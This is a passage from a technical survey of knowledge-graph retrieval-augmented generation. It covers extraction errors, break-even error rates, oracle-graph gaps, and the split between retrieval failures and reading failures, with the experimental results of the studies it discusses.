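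Tests with text passages support the idea that plausibility affects how much models rely on the information they are given. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models were more likely to answer from memory when the passage was less plausible. *MillStone* (2025) summarises similar results from ConflictBank, a set of 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence built from Wikidata. Conflicts that seemed reasonable confused models more than explicit factual errors did.

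ConflictBank also found that larger models were more susceptible to such conflicts than smaller ones from the same family, so a more capable model is not necessarily better at rejecting false triples. Dell'Oro's test of the full-size GPT-4.1 is consistent with this, though it used only 86 questions. With Graph-Constrained Reasoning, the model followed slight changes 72% of the time, the same as the nano version. It followed meaningless strings 50% of the time, compared with 28% for nano.

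### Better models have a lower break-even point

Dell'Oro's results make it possible to estimate how many false answers a graph can contain before it does more harm than good. Let A be the model's accuracy alone, T its accuracy with the correct graph and F its accuracy with the altered one. If the graph gives a false answer to a share d of the questions, overall accuracy is

(1 − d)T + dF

This equals A when

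d = (T − A) / (T − F)

The table applies the formula to the slight changes. It counts only the original answers as correct.

| Model and system | Alone (A) | Correct graph (T) | Altered graph (F) | Break-even share (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, Graph-Constrained Reasoning | 58% | 87% | 10% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, Reasoning on Graphs | 58% | 80% | 21% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1, Graph-Constrained Reasoning | 76% | 88% | 13% | 16% |
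| GPT-4.1, Reasoning on Graphs | 76% | 91% | 30% | 25% |

By this estimate, a graph that gave false answers to 30% of the questions would still help GPT-4.1 nano, but it would make GPT-4.1 less accurate than it is without the graph, because GPT-4.1 has more correct answers to lose. The 50% threshold from OKGQA-P therefore shouldn't be applied to current models, which have far more factual knowledge than the models in that test.

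The break-even share is a percentage of questions, so the corresponding percentage of false triples can be much lower. Suppose every question needs three triples, errors are independent, and one false triple does as much harm as an altered answer. Then false triples would affect 16% of the questions when only about 6% of the triples are false.

The estimates are rough. The 95% interval for GPT-4.1's accuracy without a graph runs from 66% to 84%, so its break-even point could be much higher or close to zero. The answer key also marks some correct answers wrong. Dell'Oro inspected 100 replies marked wrong in the test without a graph and judged 44 correct. If the same proportion held for all of GPT-4.1 nano's errors, its accuracy without a graph would be about 76%, and its break-even point with Graph-Constrained Reasoning would fall from 38% to about 14%. The scores with a graph might also rise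 after such a correction, but probably by less, because names copied from the graph already match the answer key.

A single question is also a poor test of whether a model has learned a fact, since the answer can be right by chance or wrong because of the wording. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) introduces a stricter method with facts from DBpedia. It counts a fact as known only if the model correctly answers three versions of the question without any context, and as unknown only if the model gets all three wrong. It excludes facts with mixed results and pairs the rest with correct and incorrect passages. Using the same method with triples instead of passages, and a permissive prompt in every condition, would give a more reliable estimate of the break-even point.

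## Graphs that language models extract from text

Most of the experiments so far used existing graphs, such as Wikidata and DBpedia. A company that has only manuals and reports must build its own graph, and it can have a language model extract the triples from those documents. Extraction misses some triples and adds false ones. In a test on Latin American culture, an extracted graph helped a small model a great deal, but the source text helped more.

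### From documents to triples

Building the graph usually takes four steps:

1. A program splits each document into chunks. *How to Mitigate Information Loss in Knowledge Graphs for GraphRAG* (2025) uses chunks of up to 512 tokens that overlap by 64, so that a fact on a boundary is less likely to be cut in two.
2. A language model reads each chunk and writes down the entities and relations as triples, ideally with a record of where each one came from.
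3. A program or model merges different names for the same entity, such as "Macron" and "Emmanuel Macron".
4. The merged names link triples from different chunks and documents into one graph.

*Less is More* (2025) argues that without merging, searching the graph amounts to picking separate triples, so any advantage over ordinary text retrieval must come from the connections that merging creates.

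Suppose a document contains this passage:

> François Hollande was president of France from 2012 to 2017. Emmanuel Macron, his former economy minister, succeeded him. Macron's wife, Brigitte Macron, taught at a school in Amiens.

Three extraction errors could follow.

| Error | What the graph contains | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Lost qualifier | (France, president, François Hollande), without the dates | France seems to have two current presidents |
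| Wrong merge | One "Macron" node for husband and wife | France's president seems to have taught in Amiens |
| Invented relation | (François Hollande, lived in, Amiens) | The graph supports a claim that the passage never makes |

Merging too little also causes problems. *Beyond Explicit Edges* (Gao and Metaxas, 2026) describes an extractor that created separate nodes for "butterfly", "butterflies", "adult butterflies" and "female butterflies" from one article. A search that starts at "butterfly" may never reach facts attached to the other three. But merging all four would attach egg-laying to butterflies in general, including males.

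Extractors also differ widely in how much they extract. From the same articles of about 1,000 words, Microsoft's GraphRAG produced 14 nodes on average and OpenIE, an older extraction method, produced 189.

### How often extraction goes wrong

In *Toward Robust GraphRAG*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled 300 questions from MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, three sets of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. For each hop in the reasoning, they checked by hand whether the extracted graph captured the relation stated in the supporting sentence. The best extraction model captured only 68% of these relations.

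Most of the errors fell into two groups, spurious triples and incomplete information. Spurious triples look plausible but are not supported by the text. Some are too vague, as when "nominated for" an Academy Award becomes "associated with" it. Others link two entities only because they appear in the same sentence, or reverse the meaning, as when a finding of no link between a drug and strokes becomes a triple linking them. Incomplete information includes missing triples and lost qualifiers such as dates.

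By the same calculation as for missing triples, a rate of 68% would leave 31% of three-hop chains intact. The actual effect is probably smaller, because a lost date matters only if the question depends on it.

Nishida, Munne and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GraphRAG*, measured how such errors affect answers. They compared human-annotated triples with triples that GPT-4o-mini extracted from the same documents, keeping the rest of the system the same. They scored the system by the share of all correct answers that it gave.

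| Documents | Annotated triples | GPT-4o-mini's triples |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts | 56.7% | 28.0% |
| Wikipedia articles | 26.7% | 21.1% |

Only 38% of the relations that GPT-4o-mini extracted from biomedical abstracts, and 11% of those it extracted from Wikipedia, matched the annotations. Smaller models fine-tuned on annotated examples reached about 66% on both, so a larger general-purpose model does not necessarily extract relations more accurately.

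These comparisons probably exaggerate the damage. Nishida and colleagues generated the questions from the annotated triples, so the annotated graph always contains the answers. A true triple that the annotators left out also counts as an extraction error.

### Text against triples on LatamQA

*Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) compares an extracted graph with the text it came from. The test questions are from LatamQA, a set of 5,848 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Each question is based on a different Spanish Wikipedia article about Latin American music, food, literature or another subject. KGGen, a tool running on the language model Mistral Small 3.2, extracted the graph from these articles.

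The reader was Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that the researchers chose because it did not already know most of the answers. It answered under four conditions:

- With no context, it relied on what it had learned in training.
- With text retrieval, it received the five chunks most similar to the question and its options.
- With top triples, it received the individual triples most similar to the question and its options.
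- With G-Retriever, it received a connected subgraph as text, plus a list of numbers that a trained network computed from that subgraph.

The researchers then repeated the three retrieval conditions with the search restricted to the article that each question came from.

| Condition | Normal search | Correct article only |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 60.2% | – |
| Top triples | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| G-Retriever | 89.7% | 90.3% |
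| Text retrieval | 93.4% | 96.7% |

Every graph method outscored the model with no context. The weakest, an untrained version of G-Retriever that supplied the connected subgraph only as text, scored 73.1%, 13 points above the model alone. The prompt with triples was permissive, so it did not put the baseline at an unfair disadvantage. Top triples corrected a net 39% of the model's mistakes, G-Retriever 74% and text retrieval 83%.

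Restricting the search to the right article lowered G-Retriever's error rate only from 10.3% to 9.7%, a change smaller than the variation between test runs. This suggests that most of its mistakes did not come from picking facts from the wrong articles. With the same restriction, text retrieval's error rate halved, from 6.6% to 3.3%. The same reader could therefore answer nearly every question from the article's text but not from the triples extracted from it. Poulenard and colleagues conclude that most of G-Retriever's remaining errors come from information lost in extraction.

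A second graph supports this conclusion. The researchers extracted it from the same articles but gave the extraction model hints about the entities and relations that the test questions needed. G-Retriever's accuracy rose to 91.4% and that of top triples to 77.9%, so the standard extraction had evidently left out some useful facts. Nobody could build such a graph in practice, because they would need to know the questions in advance.

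However, the restricted search does not prove that extraction caused every remaining error. G-Retriever still had to choose triples from within the article, and the language model had to interpret them. A more direct test would check, for each wrong answer, whether the graph contained the needed triple, whether the retriever selected it and whether the language model used it.

Extraction also can't explain why top triples did so badly. Both graph methods used the same extracted triples, yet G-Retriever scored 12 points higher when both searched only the correct article. The obvious difference is that Poulenard and colleagues trained G-Retriever, but not top triples or text retrieval, on other LatamQA questions. The trained numbers alone, without any triples written as text, scored between 86% and 89%.

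Some of G-Retriever's gain may therefore come from learning how LatamQA questions work rather than from the facts in the graph. Training the same kind of numerical prompt without any facts would be a useful control. Without further training, the system also raised accuracy on Portuguese questions about literature from 53.4% to 91.2%. It is therefore unlikely to have simply memorised Spanish answers, but the Portuguese questions had the same format.

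LatamQA favours text in one respect, because no question requires linking facts from several articles. Its multiple-choice format probably helps the graph, since a partly relevant triple can rule out wrong options without stating the answer. The graph did better than text in one category, food, where G-Retriever scored 93.0% and text retrieval 87.4%. Poulenard and colleagues suggest that using triples filtered out distracting passages with similar wording, but they did not test this.

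The graph's clearest advantage was shorter context, which averaged 875 tokens per prompt, compared with 2,814 for text. But extraction cost about €72, and each training run in the test took nearly three hours.

### Falling back on the source text

Correcting every triple in an extracted graph would be expensive. Ma and colleagues instead changed the search, so that it uses the graph where the evidence looks clear and returns to the documents where it doesn't. Their system, CS-RAG, works in four steps:

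1. A language model rewrites the question as a series of triples with blanks, and lists several wordings for each relation. For example, "nominated for" might also appear as "up for".
2. The system looks at triples one hop from a known entity and keeps those whose relation matches one of the wordings.
3. It checks whether one candidate stands out. If so, the search continues from there. If not, it searches the source text for that hop.
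4. The language model answers from the source passages behind the chosen triples, along with any passages found by the text search.

For the check in step 3, the system converts the candidates' matching scores into probabilities p that add up to 1, then calculates the effective number of candidates:

N = 1 / Σp²

If two candidates have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, N is 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2. If both have 0.5, N is 2. With a threshold of 1.5, the system accepts the result in the first case and searches the text in the second. Whenever it accepts a result, the leading candidate has a probability of at least 1 / 1.5, or 67%.

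This check could catch the lost qualifier in the passage about France. If the graph lists both Hollande and Macron as president and they score equally, N is 2 and the system goes back to the passage, which gives the dates. But if the extraction model had kept only the Hollande triple, N would be 1 and the system would accept it without testing whether it was true, because the check only measures whether candidates compete. According to GPT-4o-mini's judgments, the evidence supported at least one candidate in 82% to 95% of the accepted hops.

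Ma and colleagues tested CS-RAG and other graph systems on graphs that five models extracted. The table shows token F1 on HotpotQA with graphs from the weakest extraction model and from GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Graph from Qwen3 1.7B | Graph from GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | 22.8 | 64.7 |
| GFM-RAG | 28.5 | 68.0 |
| NeuroPath | 34.2 | 64.9 |
| CS-RAG | 66.4 | 69.8 |

CS-RAG led by 32 points on the poor graph but by less than 2 on the better one. GFM-RAG beat CS-RAG by 6 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA with the better graph. The correction therefore mainly protects against bad extraction.

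Most of that protection comes from searching the documents. With the poor graph, only 16% of the hops on HotpotQA passed the check, so the system searched the documents for the other 84%. In tests of an earlier version, disabling the check and always continuing through the graph lowered F1 by 3 to 6 points. That version averaged 64.3 F1 across the three question sets, compared with 56.4 for the best text-only method. Some of this advantage could have come from breaking the question into steps, but the study has no condition that does this without a graph.

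*A2RAG* (2026) reports a similar benefit from returning to the source text. Its experiment simulated poor extraction by deleting nodes from the graph while leaving the documents intact. With 40% of the nodes deleted, a graph-only system found 44.5% of the needed passages on HotpotQA, down from 67.5%. A2RAG, which uses the graph to locate the source text, found 59.7%, down from 73.6%.

### Sending only some questions to the graph

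Gao and Metaxas's system chooses between text retrieval and graph search for each question. A language model first judges whether the question needs at least three hops. If not, the system answers it using ordinary text retrieval and accepts the answer if its confidence rating is above 0.8. All other questions go to a graph search called INSES.

Like Think-on-Graph, INSES has a language model explore the graph hop by hop, but it also adds temporary links between nodes with similar names. A search can then move from "Springfield" to "Springfield Illinois" even if the extractor never merged them. The links last for only one question, so a wrong link does not permanently damage the graph.

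The table shows the share of questions answered with an exact match. GLM-4, a language model from 2024, wrote the answers.

| Method | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 15 | 32 | 41 |
| No retrieval, with worked examples | 24 | 38 | 51 |
| Text retrieval, 10 results | 33 | 41 | 67 |
| Graph search, extracted links only | 32 | 57 | 53 |
| Graph search with similar names | 44 | 63 | 58 |
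| Text or graph, chosen for each question | 46 | 67 | 68 |

The graph search beat text retrieval by 11 points on MuSiQue and 22 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but lost by 9 on HotpotQA. When the system chose a method for each question, it sent 86% of the HotpotQA questions to text retrieval, which brought its score back to about that of text alone. On the other two sets, it split the questions about equally between the two methods and scored slightly higher than the graph search. Choosing a method for each question therefore avoids most of the loss from using a graph where text works better, and it also saves repeated calls to the language model.

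The rows for similar names also show how much unmerged names can lower scores. The temporary links added 12 points on MuSiQue and 5 to 6 on the other sets, without changing the extracted triples.

An extracted graph can do worse than no retrieval. On HotpotQA, Microsoft's GraphRAG scored 43% to 47%, below the 51% for GLM-4 with worked examples alone. When a model judged the answers, the order reversed, with GraphRAG at 61% to 63% and GLM-4 at 57%. GraphRAG answers from summaries of clusters of entities, which Gao and Metaxas consider a poor fit for short factual questions.

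Nishida and colleagues found the same weakness and a way to reduce it. Their default system also summarised large clusters, and did slightly worse than text retrieval. On the biomedical questions, it found only 11.7% of the correct answers, even with annotated triples. Grouping each entity with its immediate neighbours, and listing the triples instead of summarising them, raised this to 56.7%. With the same changes, the system found 28.0% using GPT-4o-mini's triples, which was probably still better than text retrieval.

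These questions suit a graph unusually well. Answering some of them means listing every chemical that causes any of the diseases a given drug causes. Such questions have 40 correct answers on average, scattered over many abstracts, so a few retrieved passages can't cover them all. A graph can collect the links from those abstracts in one place.

### Graphs built from unreliable documents

*Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* tests whether turning noisy documents into a graph makes them easier to use. For each question, GPT-4o-mini extracted a graph from five retrieved documents, some of which contained irrelevant or inaccurate information. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o-mini then answered the question. The table gives accuracy on questions that combine facts from several documents.

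| Reader and source | No noisy documents | 20% noisy | 40% noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, text | 55 | 51 | 34 |
| GPT-3.5, graph with the same prompt | 84 | 79 | 71 |
| GPT-3.5, graph with the best prompt | 87 | 83 | 78 |
| GPT-4o-mini, text | 82 | 79 | 80 |
| GPT-4o-mini, graph with the same prompt | 80 | 78 | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini, graph with the best prompt | 88 | 86 | 83 |

GPT-3.5 gained at least 28 points from the graph at every noise level. With essentially the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini lost 1 to 7 points, and gained only when the researchers also changed the prompt. They did not test the new prompts with text, so those gains may not have come from the graph. In a separate test on simpler questions, the graph helped GPT-4o-mini only at the lowest noise level, 20%.

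GPT-3.5 also had an advantage unrelated to graphs, because the stronger GPT-4o-mini had already extracted the facts from the documents. A fairer test would have GPT-4o-mini summarize the same documents in plain text and give GPT-3.5 the summary.

When the documents contained deliberately false facts, GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, was much less accurate with the graph than with the text. It answered 96% of these questions correctly without documents and 71% with the false text. With a graph of the same documents, it scored 11% under the same prompt and 35% under the best one. Extraction may have removed wording that made the false claims look doubtful, though the study did not test this. The best graph prompt helped GPT-3.5 a little, raising its score from 9% with the text to 24%, but it had scored 93% without documents.

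### Correct answers from faulty graphs

All of these comparisons score the final answer, which can be right even when the graph or the search is wrong. *GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) presents a system that makes such cases visible. A language model extracts each triple along with the words that support it, and a program finds the exact position of those words in the source. For each question, the model then writes a database query whose result is the answer. No language model rewrites that result, so nothing a model learned in training can enter the answer at that stage.

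The database also returns a formula that records which triples produced the answer. Multiplication means the triples were needed together, and addition means either side was enough. If triples 1 and 2 together lead to an answer and triple 3 leads to it independently, the formula is (1 × 2) + 3. A user can trace each numbered triple back to the sentence it came from.

El Amrani and Galárraga ran 400 questions, half from 2WikiMultiHopQA and half from MuSiQue. The system returned an answer to 327 of them and a complete trace for 311. A complete trace shows where each triple came from, but someone still has to read the source to see whether it supports the triple. They describe several cases in detail:

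- One question asks which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* is from. The answer, India, was correct, but the cited word "Indian" describes the film and not its director.
- Another asks when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* ceased operating. The query returned the correct year, 1986, from two well-supported triples, but it never checked that the company, Acornsoft, had published the game.
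- A third asks when the father of a man named Aldobrandino was born. The graph contained both his father and the birth date, but attached them to two different nodes for the same person, so the query returned nothing.

The first two would count as successes in every accuracy table, like the shortest-path shortcuts in the GTSQA experiments. The third would look like a missing fact, although the extraction model had found everything needed and only the merging had failed.

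These cases show that such errors occur, but El Amrani and Galárraga don't report how many of the 311 traced answers were faulty. Their language model also had access to the expected answers and the supporting reasoning while it built the graphs and wrote the queries, which could make correct answers reached in the wrong way more common than usual.

An answer score would therefore be more informative if the graph were checked too. *TRIAGE* (2026) proposes checking at three levels: whether each triple is correct and supported by the source, whether the graph is complete and consistent, and whether the system retrieves the right part of the graph and bases its answer on it. The film question fails at the first level, the question about Aldobrandino's father at the second, and the game question at the third.

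## Measuring and reading the gap to an oracle graph

When a system gives a wrong answer, the fault may lie in the graph, the search or the language model. An oracle graph, built to hold the facts each question needs, helps identify which one is at fault. On GTSQA, the best retriever that Cattaneo and colleagues tested closed about two thirds of the gap between GPT-5-mini's score without a graph and a perfect score. That fraction depends heavily on how the oracle was built, and in one chemistry test, a real retriever led to better results than ideal evidence did.

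### The share of the gap closed

Let B be a model's accuracy with no graph, R its accuracy with retrieved triples and O its accuracy with the oracle graph. Then

share of the gap closed = (R − B) / (O − B)

A value of 0 means the retrieved triples did not change accuracy, and a value of 1 means they raised it as much as the oracle graph did. The value is negative if the triples lowered accuracy and exceeds 1 if they raised it more than the oracle graph did.

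GPT-5-mini answered 31.4% of GTSQA's questions correctly alone and 78.2% with SubgraphRAG. If we assume 100% accuracy with the oracle graph, SubgraphRAG closed 68% of the gap, since (78.2 − 31.4) / (100 − 31.4) = 46.8 / 68.6. The table applies the same calculation to Cattaneo and colleagues' results for two reader models.

| Retriever | GPT-4o-mini: Hits | Share of gap closed | GPT-5-mini: Hits | Share of gap closed |
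|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | – | 31.4 | – |
| Plan-on-Graph | 32.9 | 15% | 41.7 | 15% |
| Think-on-Graph | 45.7 | 31% | 53.0 | 31% |
| Graph-Constrained Reasoning | 49.9 | 37% | 56.6 | 37% |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 57.6 | 46% | 67.5 | 53% |
| SubgraphRAG | 61.6 | 51% | 78.2 | 68% |

GPT-5-mini scored higher than the older model with every retriever, but it closed the same share of the gap with the first three, which return fewer than ten triples per question. It closed a larger share only with Reasoning on Graphs and SubgraphRAG, which return about 72 and 200 triples. This fits the finding that better readers make better use of long lists. Graph-Constrained Reasoning is the cleanest comparison because both models received the same triples. The two agents search using the reader model, so their triples changed with the model.

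The share is also less sensitive to the scoring method than the gain. When a language model judges the answers instead of exact match, SubgraphRAG's gain for GPT-5-mini falls from 47 points to 43. The share stays at 68% because GPT-5-mini's score on its own is higher under the judge, which also makes the gap smaller.

But the share of the gap closed doesn't carry over to a harder search. In Georgiev and colleagues' tests with GPT-5, again assuming an oracle of 100%, SubgraphRAG closed 71% of the gap on the prepared graphs, but only 23% when it had to find the seed entities itself and search graphs drawn from all of Wikidata.

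### Where the 100% comes from

GPT-4o-mini's oracle score is 100% by construction. Cattaneo and colleagues gave it the supporting triples for 1,630 candidate questions and kept only those it answered correctly in both of two tries. If it failed on the reworded version, they tried the original wording. Only eight questions failed with both wordings, two because of spelling or matching problems and six because the wording was ambiguous. Without this filter, the oracle score would still have been about 99.5%.

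The 100% oracle score for GPT-5-mini is an assumption, because the published results don't include its score with the oracle triples. It is the stronger model, so its score is probably close to 100%, but it might misread a few questions or word some answers in a way that exact match rejects. SubgraphRAG would have closed 74% of the gap if the true oracle score were 95%, and 80% if it were 90%. Assuming a score of 100% therefore gives the lowest possible share of the gap closed.

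This matters more when the model already does well. On Mintaka, GPT-5-mini scored 79.1% alone and 85.8% with SubgraphRAG. No oracle exists for these questions, so the share of the gap that SubgraphRAG closed is little more than a guess. The gain of 6.7 points would be 32% of the gap if an oracle scored 100%, but 61% if it scored 90%.

An oracle's measured accuracy can be well below 100%. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on KGQAGen-10k, using a language model to check any answer that failed exact match. GPT-4o scored 54.2% alone, 60.2% with Plan-on-Graph and 84.9% when given the supporting triples, which is the oracle score. Plan-on-Graph closed 19% of the gap between GPT-4o alone and the oracle. Assuming an oracle score of 100% would have reduced that figure to 13%.

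Zhang and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. That is plausible, but the test may have understated how well the retrievers work. Cattaneo and colleagues point out that KGQAGen-10k supplies only the entity used to grow the question's subgraph, and the question may not mention that entity. A retriever that starts there may fail because of its starting point rather than its search. Supplying this entity can also make a question too easy, because it often gives away the answer.

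### Three kinds of oracle

GTSQA's oracle contains only the supporting triples, such as the two needed to answer the question about the spouse of France's president. Canedo's standard oracle adds true facts about nearby entities until there are 50 triples, which is closer to what a good retriever would return. A third kind of oracle runs the correct database query on a graph with facts removed, to find which answers the remaining data still support.

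| Oracle | What it supplies if the spouse triple is missing from the working graph | What the gap to it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact triples | Both needed triples, taken from the complete graph | Missing data, search errors and the effect of irrelevant triples |
| Exact triples plus nearby facts | Both needed triples and up to 48 others | Missing data and search errors, but less of the effect of irrelevant triples |
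| Exact query on the damaged graph | Nothing | Search errors, but not missing data |

Partial oracles are possible too, such as the LatamQA test that restricted the search to the correct article.

Choosing between the first two oracles makes only a modest difference in Canedo's data. In one experiment, F1 was 0.604 with the exact triples and 0.578 with the full subgraph. Canedo tested no retriever, but suppose one scored 0.40 under the strict prompt. Without facts, the model scored 0.035 under that prompt, so the retriever would close 64% of the gap to the first oracle and 67% of the gap to the second. The choice of baseline matters far more. If the model without facts may answer freely, it scores 0.299, and the same retriever would close only 33% or 36% of the gap from that baseline, so the prompts have to match here as well.

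The third kind of oracle can change the conclusion. *NGDBench* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that uses damaged copies of a financial transaction graph, a social network and the medical graph PrimeKG. The damage includes missing links, false links and corrupted descriptions. The researchers ran each question's correct query on the damaged copy and compared the result with the answer from the clean graph. The language models had to write their own queries from the English questions.

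The table covers questions whose answer is a list of entities. It splits the gap between the best model's F1 and a perfect score of 1 into two parts.

| Graph | Exact query on damaged graph | Best model | Lost to the damage | Lost by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 0.471 | 0.456 | 0.529 | 0.015 |
| Social network | 0.911 | 0.571 | 0.089 | 0.340 |
| PrimeKG | 0.790 | 0.537 | 0.210 | 0.253 |

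Measured against the clean graph, the best model on the financial data did worse than the best models on the other two datasets, and almost all of its shortfall came from damage to the data. Even the correct query did hardly any better than the model on the damaged data, so better queries would gain almost nothing there, and the data need repair. On the social network, the damage lowered the correct query's score only slightly, and most of the shortfall came from the model's queries.

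The accuracy possible with a damaged graph also depends on the question. When the financial questions asked for a number, such as a total or an average, the median error was only 4% for the exact query and about 10% for the best models, even though the same damage cut F1 by more than half on lists.

A language model could score higher than the exact query on the damaged graph, because it might recognise a false link or supply a missing fact from memory. Li and colleagues describe that query as an upper bound for methods restricted to the damaged data. NGDBench has no condition without a graph, so we can't calculate the share of the gap closed from its results. The results do show that a small fixed number of triples suits list questions poorly. A retriever that supplied the 15 triples most similar to the question scored an F1 below 0.01 on these questions for all three graphs.

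### Oracle graphs that lack the answer

An oracle graph built from the correct reasoning should contain the answer, but it may not. For each question, Canedo checked whether the oracle graph contained every correct answer.

| Hops | Oracle graphs that contain every correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46 of 46 |
| 2 | 30 of 36 |
| 3 | 11 of 23 |
| 4 | 4 of 11 |

These figures leave out seven questions whose answers are counts, which could not appear in a graph as entities.

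The failures came from the program that extracted the graphs. For a four-hop question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the oracle graph describes the explorer Alexander von Humboldt, the racing driver Jenson Button and the politician Alex Salmond, because the entity linker picked the wrong Alexander. Coverage also falls partly because the three- and four-hop questions come from QALD, where a question has 7.7 correct answers on average, compared with 3.1 in LC-QuAD. A graph that misses even one correct answer counts as incomplete.

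A weak oracle can make a retriever look good. Under the strict prompt, F1 on the four-hop questions was 0.061 with no facts and 0.208 with the oracle graph. A retriever that scored 0.17 would close 74% of that gap and still get most of the answers wrong. On the question involving an Alexander, a retriever that found the right one could beat the oracle.

Researchers can reduce this problem by calculating the gap only on questions whose oracle graph contains every answer and the chain of triples that leads to it.

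### Retrieval failures and reading failures

Another way to find the cause of errors is to split the questions by whether the retrieved context contains the answer. Let c be the share of questions whose context does, which is the answer coverage. Overall accuracy is then

accuracy = c × a(covered) + (1 − c) × a(uncovered)

where a(covered) and a(uncovered) are the model's accuracy on the two groups. A wrong answer to an uncovered question counts as a retrieval failure, and a wrong answer to a covered question counts as a reading failure.

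*The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo, 2026) applies this split to KET-RAG, a system that extracts a graph from documents and gives the model about 10,000 tokens of entity descriptions, relations, summaries and source text. On MuSiQue, the context contained the answer to 386 of 500 questions (77.2%), but Llama 3.1 8B answered only 23.6% correctly.

| | Questions | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
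|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the context | 386 | 106 | 280 | 27.5% |
| Answer not in the context | 114 | 12 | 102 | 10.5% |
| All | 500 | 118 | 382 | 23.6% |

The formula gives 0.772 × 27.5 + 0.228 × 10.5 = 23.6. Reading failures account for 280 of the 382 errors (73%), and for at least 80% of the errors on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of what better retrieval or better reading would achieve. If the retriever put every answer in the context and the model read as well as it does now, accuracy would rise only to 27.5%. If the model answered correctly whenever the current retriever put the answer in the context, accuracy would reach 79.6%. Both are extreme cases, and the first assumes that the questions the retriever missed are no harder to answer from the context than the ones it covered.

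Two results confirm that many of these errors were reading failures. The larger Llama 3.3 70B answered 35.2% of the same questions correctly from the same context. Zarrinkia and colleagues also changed the prompt so that the model first wrote the question as a graph query with blanks, then filled in each blank from the context. This raised the 70B model's accuracy to 43.8% and the 8B model's to 28.8% without changing retrieval.

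However, most of the 8B model's failures under the original prompt were refusals. It declined to answer 52.0% of the questions and answered 24.4% falsely. Under the new prompt it declined 20.6% and answered 50.6% falsely, so its accuracy rose by 5 points but its rate of false answers more than doubled. If a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a false answer −1, its average score would fall from about −0.01 to −0.22. By contrast, the 70B model's accuracy rose by 8.6 points and its refusals fell by 8.2, so its false answers became slightly less common.

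The split also depends on what counts as covered. Zarrinkia and colleagues checked only whether the context contained the final answer, but a MuSiQue question needs two to four facts. If a question asks where the wife of France's president taught, the context might say that Brigitte Macron taught in Amiens but not who the president is or whom he married. The model then can't work out the answer from the context. Their method would count this as a reading failure, even though the retriever missed two of the three needed facts.

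A study of ordinary text retrieval suggests that this happens often. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) used questions that need two to four facts from different news articles. When they retrieved the ten most similar passages out of 6,296, the passages included at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions but every needed fact for only 19%.

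GPT-5 answered 60% of a sample of 50 questions correctly with those ten passages, so 40% were wrong. If the same retrieval rates hold for the sample, the definition of coverage determines whether most of these errors count as reading or retrieval failures. If a question counts as covered when at least one needed fact is retrieved, 18% of the questions are uncovered. Retrieval failures can then account for at most 18 of the 40 points of error, and reading failures must account for at least 22. If a question counts as covered only when every needed fact is retrieved, 19% are covered. Reading failures can then account for at most 19 points, and retrieval failures must account for at least 21.

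Banerjee and colleagues also gave the models the full text of every article that contained a needed fact, mixed with 20 other articles.

| Model | Ten retrieved passages | All needed articles guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 78% |

The differences of 26 to 34 points are too large to dismiss, even with only 50 questions. But they don't measure retrieval alone, because the retriever had to search all 609 articles while the models in the second condition had only a couple of dozen to read. A fairer test used the same 11 research papers in both conditions. All five models still scored higher when they read all the papers than with the best retrieval, but only by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, on 38 questions.

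The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. One tested small and mid-sized Llama models and counted a question as covered if the answer appeared anywhere. The other tested much stronger models and also checked whether every needed fact was present. Stronger models make fewer reading errors, so missing facts account for a larger share of their remaining errors.

The results on GTSQA are similar. SubgraphRAG's triples lacked the answer for 14.7% of the questions, and GPT-5-mini got 21.8% wrong. Missing answers could therefore explain up to about two thirds of the errors, and missing intermediate triples could explain some of the rest.

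### When a real retriever beats ideal evidence

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) found that an oracle's score is not always the highest a retriever can reach, though it is often treated that way. The study tested eleven models on 1,186 chemistry questions that need one to four hops. The evidence was text instead of triples, but the oracle follows the same idea because it consists of exactly the paragraphs from which each question was written.

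The competing system retrieves evidence in stages:

1. It searches with the original question and gives the model ten passages.
2. The model writes a partial answer and decides whether it needs more evidence.
3. If it does, it writes a new query for the next missing fact. It then receives ten new passages, along with the best two from each earlier search.
4. After at most five searches, the model answers from the passages.

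On average, the models scored 37.2% with no evidence, 69.1% with the ideal paragraphs and 80.9% with repeated retrieval. By the gap formula, repeated retrieval closed 137% of the gap on average and 207% for GPT-4o. The measure gives such odd results when the supposed ceiling, here the score with the ideal paragraphs, is too low.

Most of the excess came from how the models answered. GPT-4o's replies averaged 449 tokens with repeated retrieval but only 10 with the ideal paragraphs, too few to work through several hops. Astaraki and colleagues therefore reran three of the models with the ideal paragraphs and an instruction to reason step by step.

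| Model | No evidence | Ideal evidence | Ideal evidence, step by step | Repeated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 56.3 | 78.1 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.5 | 68.1 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
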